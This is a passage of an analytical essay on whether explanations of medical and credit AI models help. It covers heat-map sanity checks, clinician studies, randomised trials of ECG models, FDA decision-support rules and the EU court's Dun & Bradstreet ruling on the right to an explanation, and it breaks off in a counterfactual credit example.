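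Suppose one channel responds to hazy lung tissue (weight 1) and another responds to wires and tubes (weight 0.5). If their values in one region are 4 and 2, the region's heat is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If the values are 0 and 10, the heat is also 5. The region looks the same on the map whether the model relied mostly on the lung or entirely on a wire lying across it.

People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the example of a map that highlights the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the model used it. But the same area might contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which can be correlated with melanoma in the training photographs.

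Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that this is mainly a problem with images. Each input from a patient's records has a name, so a doctor who learns that body-mass index and blood sugar drove a score can consider whether that makes sense. If the biased heart-failure model had taken body-mass index as a named input, an attribution could have identified it. But the theorems on attribution showed that even a correct score for body-mass index may not tell the doctor whether a higher value would raise or lower the risk.

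### Maps that survive the loss of the model

A heat map can also look convincing while having little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing learned was left. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

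Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. In another test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

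Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but throws away negative values on the way back through the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as essentially an edge detector, a simple filter that traces the outlines in a picture. Such a filter needs no trained model, yet a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

The plus and minus signs in the Integrated Gradients maps became scrambled almost as soon as the team began randomising weights, but people could still make out the bird. The two-pixel model suggests why. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever its weight, so the map shows some of the picture however bad the network is.

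*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the test reveals about a method in general. On a set of specially designed tasks, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well, which suggests that the choice of task influenced the original result. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, not that it represents the model faithfully. But because Grad-CAM passed, it is less likely that the clinicians in Jabbour's study failed merely because their maps did not depend on the model.

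Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. When a heat map marks a different area than a radiologist does, the map may be inaccurate, or it may accurately show that the model relied on something other than the disease.

Maliagkani and colleagues had 21 specialists rate how well the highlighted areas of retinal scans fitted the model's diagnosis, after an earlier round had excluded methods whose maps looked anatomically implausible. They acknowledge that this measures plausibility, not what the model did. Choosing methods this way could even make errors harder to catch, because an accurate map of a model that uses a shortcut should look implausible.

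### What critics and defenders want explanations for

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) write that people expect explanations in medicine to build trust among health workers, show how a model reaches its decisions, and reduce bias. They argue that current methods are unlikely to do any of this for decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating models thoroughly instead, and caution against requiring models to be explainable before they can be used in a clinic.

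In a 2020 talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit AI systems for flaws and biases. She argued that doctors instead need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on data from a different kind of patient. She cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when it was hidden.

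Audits of this kind have worked. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeGrave and others used heat maps and artificially altered X-rays to investigate models for detecting COVID-19. Some of the models relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of an X-ray. In another case, researchers examining a model that predicted deaths in intensive care found that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor.

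Validation might not have caught such problems, because different hospitals can share a shortcut. Researchers quoted by HealthExec warn that testing on outside data may not be enough. This is a reason not to rely on validation alone, but it is consistent with Ghassemi's case for audits. Auditors can do more with heat maps than a clinician who has one map and a patient waiting for treatment. They can compare maps from thousands of X-rays and alter the images to test a suspicion, as the researchers who studied retinas did.

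Hatherley and colleagues defend giving explanations to clinicians as well. They claim that explanations can help clinicians predict how a model's output would change if the inputs changed, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. To support justification, they would combine the explanation with information about who built the system, how reliable it is and what its makers did to avoid bias.

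Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations can't match the model perfectly, because an explanation that did would make the model unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. This is a reasonable defence of explanations as an aid to understanding. It is weaker when the aim is to catch errors, because doctors looking at a heat map, unlike scientists using an idealised model, usually don't know where it is inaccurate.

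Cinà and colleagues think hospitals can use both explanation and validation. They suggest that clinicians who report odd explanations could help hospitals find faults that affect many patients. They concede that people misread explanations, but point out that researchers also misuse statistical tests and nobody concludes that science should abandon them. They recommend better training and design.

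Both sides can accept that explanations help developers and auditors. They disagree about what an explanation can do for a clinician treating one patient, and several experiments have measured this.

### Studies in which explanations helped

The most direct evidence against Jabbour's result is a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, summarised by Hatherley and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's prediction came with a heat map. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and more likely to overrule it when it was wrong.

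The task may explain the difference. A radiologist can check the coloured spot for a lesion, but when a model wrongly infers heart failure from a patient's weight, there is no such spot to check. Experience may also matter, since radiologists have more practice with X-rays than most hospital clinicians, although *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations.

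Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, avoided post-hoc explanations. Their model looks for early diabetic retinopathy by dividing a retinal photograph into small overlapping patches, scoring each patch separately and averaging the scores. The map of patch scores is part of the calculation, so it has perfect fidelity, though it doesn't show what in a patch mattered. On images where ophthalmologists had marked the damage, 94% of the patches the model highlighted contained some of it, compared with 66% for Guided Backpropagation applied to a black box. The model was nearly as accurate as the black box (90.6% against 91.4%).

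Six ophthalmologists then judged photographs without help, with the model's prediction, and with the prediction plus boxes around the most suspicious patches. The table compares their results with those from Jabbour's standard model and from a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, which Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

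| Study | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ophthalmologists | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Jabbour, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

In all three studies, most of the improvement came from the prediction. The explanation added between 0.8 and 2.8 points, and in the first two studies that addition wasn't statistically significant. The ophthalmologists were faster with the boxes, taking 11.7 seconds per photograph compared with 15.9 with the prediction alone. They also seemed to benefit more on mild disease, the hardest category, where accuracy rose from 48.3% unaided to 61.7% with the prediction and 73.3% with the boxes. But the rise from 61.7% to 73.3% could be chance, and three of the six ophthalmologists had helped write the paper.

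Of every 60 photographs, Djoumessi and colleagues deliberately chose 15 that the model got wrong. On these, neither the prediction nor the boxes made a detectable difference to the ophthalmologists' accuracy. The model's errors therefore did no measurable harm, unlike those shown to Jabbour's clinicians, but the boxes didn't help the ophthalmologists catch them, despite showing exactly which patches had produced them. With only 90 judgements of these photographs in each condition, the study could have missed a modest effect.

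### Agreeing with a model and catching its errors

An explanation can raise a doctor's overall accuracy while making the doctor worse at catching a model's errors. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A doctor who follows its advice 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, gets 62 answers right, 56 by agreeing and 6 by disagreeing. If an explanation persuades the doctor to follow the advice 90% of the time, the doctor gets 74 right, 72 by agreeing and 2 by disagreeing. The doctor's accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but the doctor now catches only 2 of the model's 20 errors instead of 6.

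Studies that report only overall accuracy can't show whether explanations improve clinicians' judgement or just make them more likely to follow the AI's advice. Some studies don't include any AI errors for clinicians to catch. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but all the advice in the study was correct.

Wrong advice from an AI can strongly influence radiologists. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

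Written explanations don't seem to solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding a written explanation raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a language model that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Doctors can check these sources, although the citations don't explain how the model reached its answer. With the model's help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians also rated whether each source supported the answer.

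In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported the model, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. Physicians who already doubted the model may have judged the sources more harshly, and the study had no group without citations. Still, the result suggests that people can catch errors when the explanation looks bad, but in nearly half of these cases it looked fine. In Jabbour's study, by contrast, maps designed to look bad did not deter clinicians from relying on the model.

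Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations usually rated well for being understandable (25 of the 33 studies that measured this) and for increasing trust (24 of 33). Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept a wrong output. Two found that they did, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians agreed with the AI on 86% of the images that researchers had deliberately made it misclassify.

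The two successes used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and think. One presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case, and the other used "frictional AI", which can mean offering several recommendations instead of one. Ordinary heat maps have a much weaker record. They sometimes help a specialist reject a wrong output, especially when the specialist is checking whether something is present at a particular spot. But a hospital that adds them to a model has little reason to expect its clinicians to catch more of the model's errors.

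## Heart tracings: relying on trials instead of explanations

A hospital that can't rely on explanations to expose a model's errors can still test whether patients do better when their doctors see the model's output. Researchers have done this in several randomised trials of models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

An ECG records the heart's electrical signals for about ten seconds through electrodes on the chest and limbs. The machine draws 12 traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. In each beat, a small P wave marks the signal spreading through the upper chambers, a sharp QRS complex marks it spreading through the lower ones, and a T wave marks their recovery. Doctors read the height, width and shape of these waves. A model gets the raw voltages, which at 500 measurements a second per lead come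 to about 60,000 numbers.

### What the models find

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but may cause no symptoms. Doctors usually measure it with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs too much to give everyone. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (Elantary and Othman, 2025) describes a 2019 Mayo Clinic network that learned from more than 44,000 ECGs paired with echocardiograms. It identified patients whose ejection fraction was below 35% with an AUC of 0.93. Cardiologists already knew ECG signs of some conditions that weaken the heart, such as tall QRS complexes in people with high blood pressure, but they couldn't diagnose weak pumping from an ECG.

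A second Mayo network screens for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that can cause strokes. The rhythm often comes and goes, so an ECG taken between episodes can look normal. The network identified people with the disorder from these normal-looking traces, with an AUC of 0.87. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, describe a later study in which 1,003 patients wore heart monitors. Doctors newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of those the network rated high-risk, compared with 3.6% of similar patients who had usual care.

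Some of the networks' apparent mistakes turned out to be early warnings. Among people whose hearts still pumped normally, those that the first network had wrongly flagged were five times as likely as the others to develop weak pumping over the next five years. This would be hard to explain if the network had only learned a quirk of the recording equipment.

Other networks predict death from ECGs, and Musa and Musa (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events* that one had an AUC of 0.85 for death within a year, even on ECGs that doctors had read as normal. They take this as proof that the network uses patterns standard reading doesn't measure. It probably does, but one of those patterns may reflect the patient's age, which networks can estimate from an ECG and which predicts death by itself.

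A network with a good AUC can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags. In one test on outpatients, a network identified 92.6% of patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly cleared 93.8% of the rest, yet only 6.9% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Those figures imply about 50 cases in every 10,000 patients. The network would flag 46 of the 50, along with about 620 people who didn't have the condition. That may be acceptable if the flag leads only to an ultrasound scan, but it wouldn't be if doctors started treatment based on the flag alone.

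### The EAGLE trial

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which tested a model that checks ECGs for signs of weak pumping. The trial took place in ordinary practice. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 American clinics and hospitals either to see the model's results or to provide usual care. The patients were 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care.

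When the model flagged a patient, the doctor got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and more emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for not ordering it. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes the accompanying report, which gave the result, a brief description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions, but did not explain what the model had found in the patient's trace.

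The table shows what happened within 90 days. A low ejection fraction here means 50% or less.

| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| All patients: new diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| All patients: echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Flagged patients: new diagnosis | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Flagged patients: echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The model flagged about 6% of patients in both groups, but the usual-care teams didn't see the flags. In both groups, nearly four in ten of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had a low ejection fraction. The extra diagnoses among flagged patients therefore came from scanning more of them. Half of the flagged patients in the AI group still had no scan.

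Yao and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.32 for the overall result, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61, which would make the result borderline statistically significant. But their p-value of 0.007 fits a lower limit of about 1.08, so the printed limit may be an error and the evidence may be stronger than it looks.

The doctors in EAGLE could check the model's flags with an echocardiogram, which measures the ejection fraction directly. An unexplained flag is much easier to accept when a safe test can confirm it or rule it out within days or weeks.

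Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined EAGLE with trials in Taiwan and Nigeria, covering 37,467 patients. Doctors with AI results made 36% more new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra for every 204 patients screened. In the Nigerian trial, everyone in the AI group had an echocardiogram at the start, so some of the extra diagnoses there may have come from the scans alone. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence "high" in their text and "low" in their table. The lower rating fits better with the problems they list, such as doctors knowing which group they were in.

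More diagnoses don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Some of the people diagnosed may have had a mild weakness that would never have troubled them, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor the similar Taiwanese trial was designed to show that patients benefited.

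### Alerts that lowered the death rate

Another Taiwanese trial did measure deaths. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to AI alerts or usual care. The model used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying. It sent the physician a warning if that risk was higher than for 95% of an earlier reference population. About a tenth of the hospital patients were above that threshold.

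Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups over time, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. The alerts could therefore have reduced deaths a lot or hardly at all. Most of the benefit went to patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care than those in the control group.

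Among high-risk patients, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. If a tenth of each group was high-risk, that is about 19 deaths against 2, which is too few for a precise estimate. The drop would also account for only about 17 of the 50 or so fewer deaths overall. In the control group, the model's score predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis as well as heart disease, so it may partly measure how ill someone is in general.

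The researchers say they don't yet fully know how the alerts reduced deaths. Physicians may have examined flagged patients sooner, or moved them to intensive care when they would otherwise have waited. Thirteen members of the team could benefit financially if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt the technology, which is a good reason for other researchers to repeat the trial.

Even so, a trial like this tests what happens when doctors change a patient's care because of a model, which validation can't do. If doctors had used the pneumonia models to send patients with asthma home, a trial could have revealed the extra deaths, but only after some participants had died, so reading the model's chart was a much better way to find the danger.

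### Is one mortality trial enough?

Musa and Musa reviewed 13 studies of about 5.9 million patients and found that ECG models predicted death with AUCs (or a closely related measure) between 0.70 and 0.89. In October 2026, they still considered it an open question whether decisions guided by such models "improve patient outcomes rather than merely reclassifying risk". Their review does not include the Taiwanese mortality trial, although their criteria allowed randomised trials and the trial had appeared well before their search ended.

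That trial is direct evidence on their question, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, another 2026 review, found no other randomised trial that reported lower mortality as its main result. In a smaller Taiwanese trial of alerts for atrial fibrillation, the share of patients prescribed a modern blood thinner rose from 12.0% to 23.3%. The trial found no significant difference in strokes or deaths, but with only 520 patients it was probably too small to detect one.

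Musa and Musa are therefore right to ask for more evidence, though some already exists. One trial with an upper confidence limit of 0.99 is a reason to run a second in a different country.

### Which parts of the trace count

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs*, tried to find out which parts of an ECG a network uses. They write that earlier heat maps highlighted many irrelevant parts of the trace and were too coarse to pick out individual waves. They designed a network that processes each lead separately before combining them, so that the map can colour each lead individually and in fine detail.

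On ECGs recorded during atrial fibrillation, the map made sense. In one example it highlighted a stretch where the P wave was missing, which is what cardiologists look for, but not a stretch with something resembling a P wave.

The network could also detect a patient's sex (AUC 0.964) and high blood pressure (0.839), neither of which doctors can readily read from an ECG. For blood pressure, the maps highlighted V1, a lead recorded just to the right of the breastbone. Using that lead alone still gave an AUC of 0.816. This confirms that V1 contains most of the useful information, but other leads record the same heartbeats and might do nearly as well. It also doesn't show how V1 differs in people with high blood pressure.

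The Taiwanese team compared their model's risk score with information doctors already use. The score was most closely related to age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score based on signs such as pulse and breathing. The link with age was mainly among low-risk patients, while heart rate and the early-warning score mattered more among those at higher risk. So some of what the model detects is familiar, and a physician who gets an alert can at least check for those signs.

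Some researchers get around the problem by splitting the prediction in two. One model identifies a recognised condition, such as atrial fibrillation, and a second step estimates the risk of death for people with that condition. Doctors can understand and check the condition identified in the first step. However, Musa and Musa point out that a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

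### Aspirin, lithium and black boxes

Alex John London argued for relying on tested accuracy in 2019, before results were available from either EAGLE or the mortality trial. Chan (2023) sets out his argument in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* to answer it. London says medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge stands up, but doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for decades, though researchers still can't explain its effect. He concludes that if good evidence that a drug works is enough to justify prescribing it, good evidence that a model is accurate should be enough to justify using it.

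Modern hospitals have many similar examples. Abgrall and colleagues mention paracetamol, and MRI scanners whose workings few doctors fully understand. They also describe the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product that warns of falling blood pressure during surgery. Its developers selected its inputs from millions of features of the blood-pressure wave, and its output has no simple physiological explanation.

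Chan replies that the two cases involve different kinds of ignorance. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works in the brain, but does know why this patient should have it. The patient has unstable moods, and lithium helped similar patients in trials. A doctor who follows a black box may know neither how the treatment works nor which facts about the patient led the model to recommend it.

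This is a good objection to a model that has only been validated, but it is much weaker once the model has been through a trial. A physician in Taiwan could say that the patient is in hospital, that their ECG set off the alert, and that fewer such patients died when doctors received the alert. That is close to what a psychiatrist can say about lithium. The physician still couldn't say what in the trace had set off the alert. How much that matters depends on whether knowing would change what they did.

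Chan would allow black boxes when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose, or when the doctor can confirm the suggestion independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker. EAGLE fits the second case because an echocardiogram can confirm the AI's suggestion. The mortality alert also fits it if the physician examines the patient and finds something wrong. If the physician finds nothing, Chan would have them ignore the alert, whereas London's argument implies they should take it seriously. The trial doesn't show how many of the avoided deaths were among patients with no visible problem, so it can't establish who is right.

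### What a trial leaves out

Trial results come from past patients in particular hospitals with particular machines. A lithium tablet is the same everywhere, but an ECG model can perform differently in a new population. In *Prognostic Value of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Electrocardiography for All-Cause Mortality*, Ahn, Jang and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.843 for predicting death, which fell to 0.758 when researchers tested models on outside data.

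An alarm threshold set at one hospital may not work elsewhere either. Lin and colleagues' review describes a mortality model that correctly cleared 75.8% of survivors at the hospital where it was developed but only 32.8% in UK Biobank, a British health study. A British hospital using the original threshold would have got false alarms for about two-thirds of the patients who survived. Local testing would reveal this without anyone having to understand the model. But if a model relies on a shortcut that a hospital later removes, for instance by replacing its ECG machines, an explanation could help staff foresee the errors.

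Another objection is that averages hide harm to individuals. The 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients in Taiwan could mean that the alerts saved 7 people and harmed nobody, or that they saved 10 and led to the deaths of 3 others, perhaps from infections caught in intensive care. Any drug trial has the same problem, and doctors deal with it by learning which patients react badly. They have some idea where to look with a drug, such as patients with weak kidneys, but with a black box they may have to compare results for one group after another, and harm to a small group could go unnoticed for a long time. An explanation would help only if clinicians could use it to recognise bad advice, and the experiments with heat maps give little reason to expect that.

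Chan's own main objection is that patients are owed reasons. The US medical code of ethics treats giving reasons as part of respecting patients. He also argues that a patient who understands an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it, and that one who knows why a treatment was chosen is more likely to put up with its side effects. He adds that patients want different things. A model might rank treatments by how long people survive, when the patient cares more about avoiding pain or keeping a clear head.

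How much a black box prevents this depends on what the doctor has to explain. A doctor in EAGLE could tell a flagged patient that nearly four in ten people like them who had a scan turned out to have a weak heart, and that a scan would show whether they had one too. Most people could make a sensible decision with that information. Someone whose doctor recommended one cancer drug over another because of an unexplained score would have much less information to decide with, particularly if no test could show whether the score was right.

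### Are doctors held to the same standard?

Doctors often can't explain their own decisions either. Abgrall and colleagues give the example of admitting someone to intensive care, which can depend on intuition and on biases the doctor isn't aware of. They describe a double standard in which people demand explanations from AI that they don't demand from clinicians. Some writers conclude that AI should only have to meet the same standard as human decision-makers.

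There are reasons to ask more of a model than of a doctor, though. A patient can question a doctor, and the doctor can reconsider, even if the reasons the doctor gives aren't quite the ones behind the decision. A doctor can also be held responsible, and Abgrall and colleagues ask how anyone can take responsibility for a decision based on a model they don't fully understand. And a fault in a widely sold model affects patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's odd habit affects only that doctor's patients.

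Those differences justify asking for more from AI, but not necessarily for more explanation. If the worry is that one fault could spread across hundreds of hospitals, the natural remedy is to test and monitor AI more than any individual doctor. The Taiwanese model has already been tested in a randomised trial of 15,965 patients. Few doctors have had their judgement tested this way, so the model has met a stricter standard of testing than the physicians who received its alerts.

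The case for explanation is stronger where people suspect unfairness. Abgrall and colleagues cite the formulas for kidney function that once included a patient's race. Including race worsened gaps in the diagnosis of kidney disease. Critics could object to the race term because it was written into the formulas, but they would first have had to find the same adjustment if a black box had learned it.

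### What the public prefers

In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues reported on British citizens' juries that had weighed accuracy against explanation. According to Abgrall and colleagues' summary, people put accuracy first in medical scenarios such as diagnosing a stroke, because a quick and correct answer leads to better outcomes. In other fields, such as criminal justice, they cared more about explanation, which they saw as a way to safeguard fairness.

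Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people thought it most important to be able to interpret an AI system when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But in those same situations, they also favoured accuracy over interpretability most strongly when they had to choose. A survey that asks only whether people want explanations will therefore understate their willingness to accept a black box.

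These preferences fit the evidence on accuracy fairly well. In criminal justice, where the juries wanted explanations, a three-rule list predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, so requiring an explanation sacrifices little accuracy. Black boxes have a bigger accuracy advantage with images and raw signals such as ECGs, where people were more willing to go without an explanation. But the juries had to assume a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and someone who accepts a black box for diagnosing strokes might change their mind if they learned that a readable model was just as good.

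Hospital staff may be harder to persuade. In a survey of intensive care professionals that Abgrall and colleagues cite, 71% doubted or weren't sure that AI could be used reliably in their decisions. The question was about reliability, so a successful trial might reassure them more than a heat map.

### The American rule on software that doctors can check

American law makes some use of explanation, but as a way for software to avoid regulation. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports medical decisions doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, explains how the agency interprets them:

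1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or the results of published studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

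The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition stop short of an interpretable model, though the condition itself sounds like a demand for one. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software or its labelling should state its purpose, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its makers developed and validated the algorithm. Much of this information is about testing, and a professional could have all of it and still be unable to follow how the software reached a particular recommendation.

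Urgency can also subject software to stricter regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software meant for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The agency hasn't defined "time-critical", but it gives an example. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement of the device rules, but not if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

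Software that fails any of the four conditions can still be sold, but it remains a device under the FDA's existing policies, as does software meant for patients or their carers. Riskier products need permission before they go on sale. AI Analytics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists models that warn of possible heart disease as class II, or moderate risk. Their makers need 510(k) clearance, which they usually get by showing that a product is as safe and effective as one already on the market. They must also meet "special controls", requirements specific to that type of device.

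One product in this class, Viz HCM, reads ECGs for signs of an abnormally thick heart muscle. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380*, doctors should use it alongside standard care, and not to rule out the disease or replace a full evaluation. In 2023, the FDA authorised the first AI system for finding a low ejection fraction from an ECG.

Better explanations would not exempt an ECG model from this process. The guidance lists the ECG waveform as an example of a pattern, so any software that analyses ECG waveforms fails the first condition, even if a doctor could check every step of its reasoning.

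## Credit refusals and passenger screening: what courts require

Credit law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons, whereas the American device rule concerns what a doctor can check. Courts have had to decide what counts as a reason when a model produced the refusal. In 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a company must explain its decision even when the model behind it is complex. In 2022 the court had barred self-learning systems from screening airline passengers, partly because people who were flagged might be unable to find out why.

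### A refusal over €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a credit refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

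The credit-scoring company had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that showed very good credit. A court in Vienna later saw clear signs that this information was false, because the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK won in an Austrian court in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done enough, so she had to sue again, this time in a Vienna court. The court asked an expert what the agency should give her, and the expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so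 that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, entitled her to.

### Neither the formula nor every step

The GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word for "meaningful" suggests "useful" in the official Dutch and Portuguese versions and "relevant" in the Romanian, while in the German and English it can mean "easy to understand" or "of some value". The Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary, so a company can't choose to meet only the least demanding one.

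The court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation. However complex the calculation was, the agency had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The theorems of Rao and Suzuki are about explanations that let someone work out a model's outputs. The Court doesn't require such explanations, and it considers a full description of the calculation a bad explanation for someone like CK. The proofs therefore don't show that companies can't comply.

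The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must still be somewhat faithful to the assessment the agency made. If the agency used one calculation for the phone company and described another to CK, a clear account of the second wouldn't be enough. The Court said the agency would have to explain the real assessment, including why its result differed from the one CK had received.

The Court based this standard on the purpose of the explanation. Under the GDPR, people can contest a fully automated decision, give their own view of it and ask for a human to intervene, but they can't use those rights effectively without understanding why the decision went against them. A scientist studying why certain people fail to pay their phone bills would need a different explanation, which the GDPR gives no right to.

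According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), a credit agency cannot avoid the duty by saying that it only supplies a score if the company making the decision "draws strongly" on that score. The Court had already ruled on this in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA.

Trade secrets don't remove the duty either. An agency that wants to protect its method must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. A court that has the formula can put CK's data into it, so it can catch a false explanation more easily than the outside auditors in Bhattacharjee's work can.

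### Earning more or owing less

The Court of Justice also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and lenders can often produce one without understanding their own model.

Suppose a lender's model approves an application when

income − 2 × debt ≥ €10,000.

An applicant earns €24,000 a year and owes €9,000.

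| | Income | Debt | Income − 2 × debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The application | €24,000 | €9,000 | €6,000 | Refused |
| Earning €4,000 more | €28,000 | €9,000 | €10,000 | Approved |
| Owing €2,000 less | €24,000 | €7,000 | €10,000 | Approved |
| Earning €2,000 more and owing €1,000 less | €26,000 | €8,000 | €10,000 | Approved |

Without describing the formula, the lender can accurately tell the applicant that earning €4,000 more or owing €2,000 less would have changed the decision.

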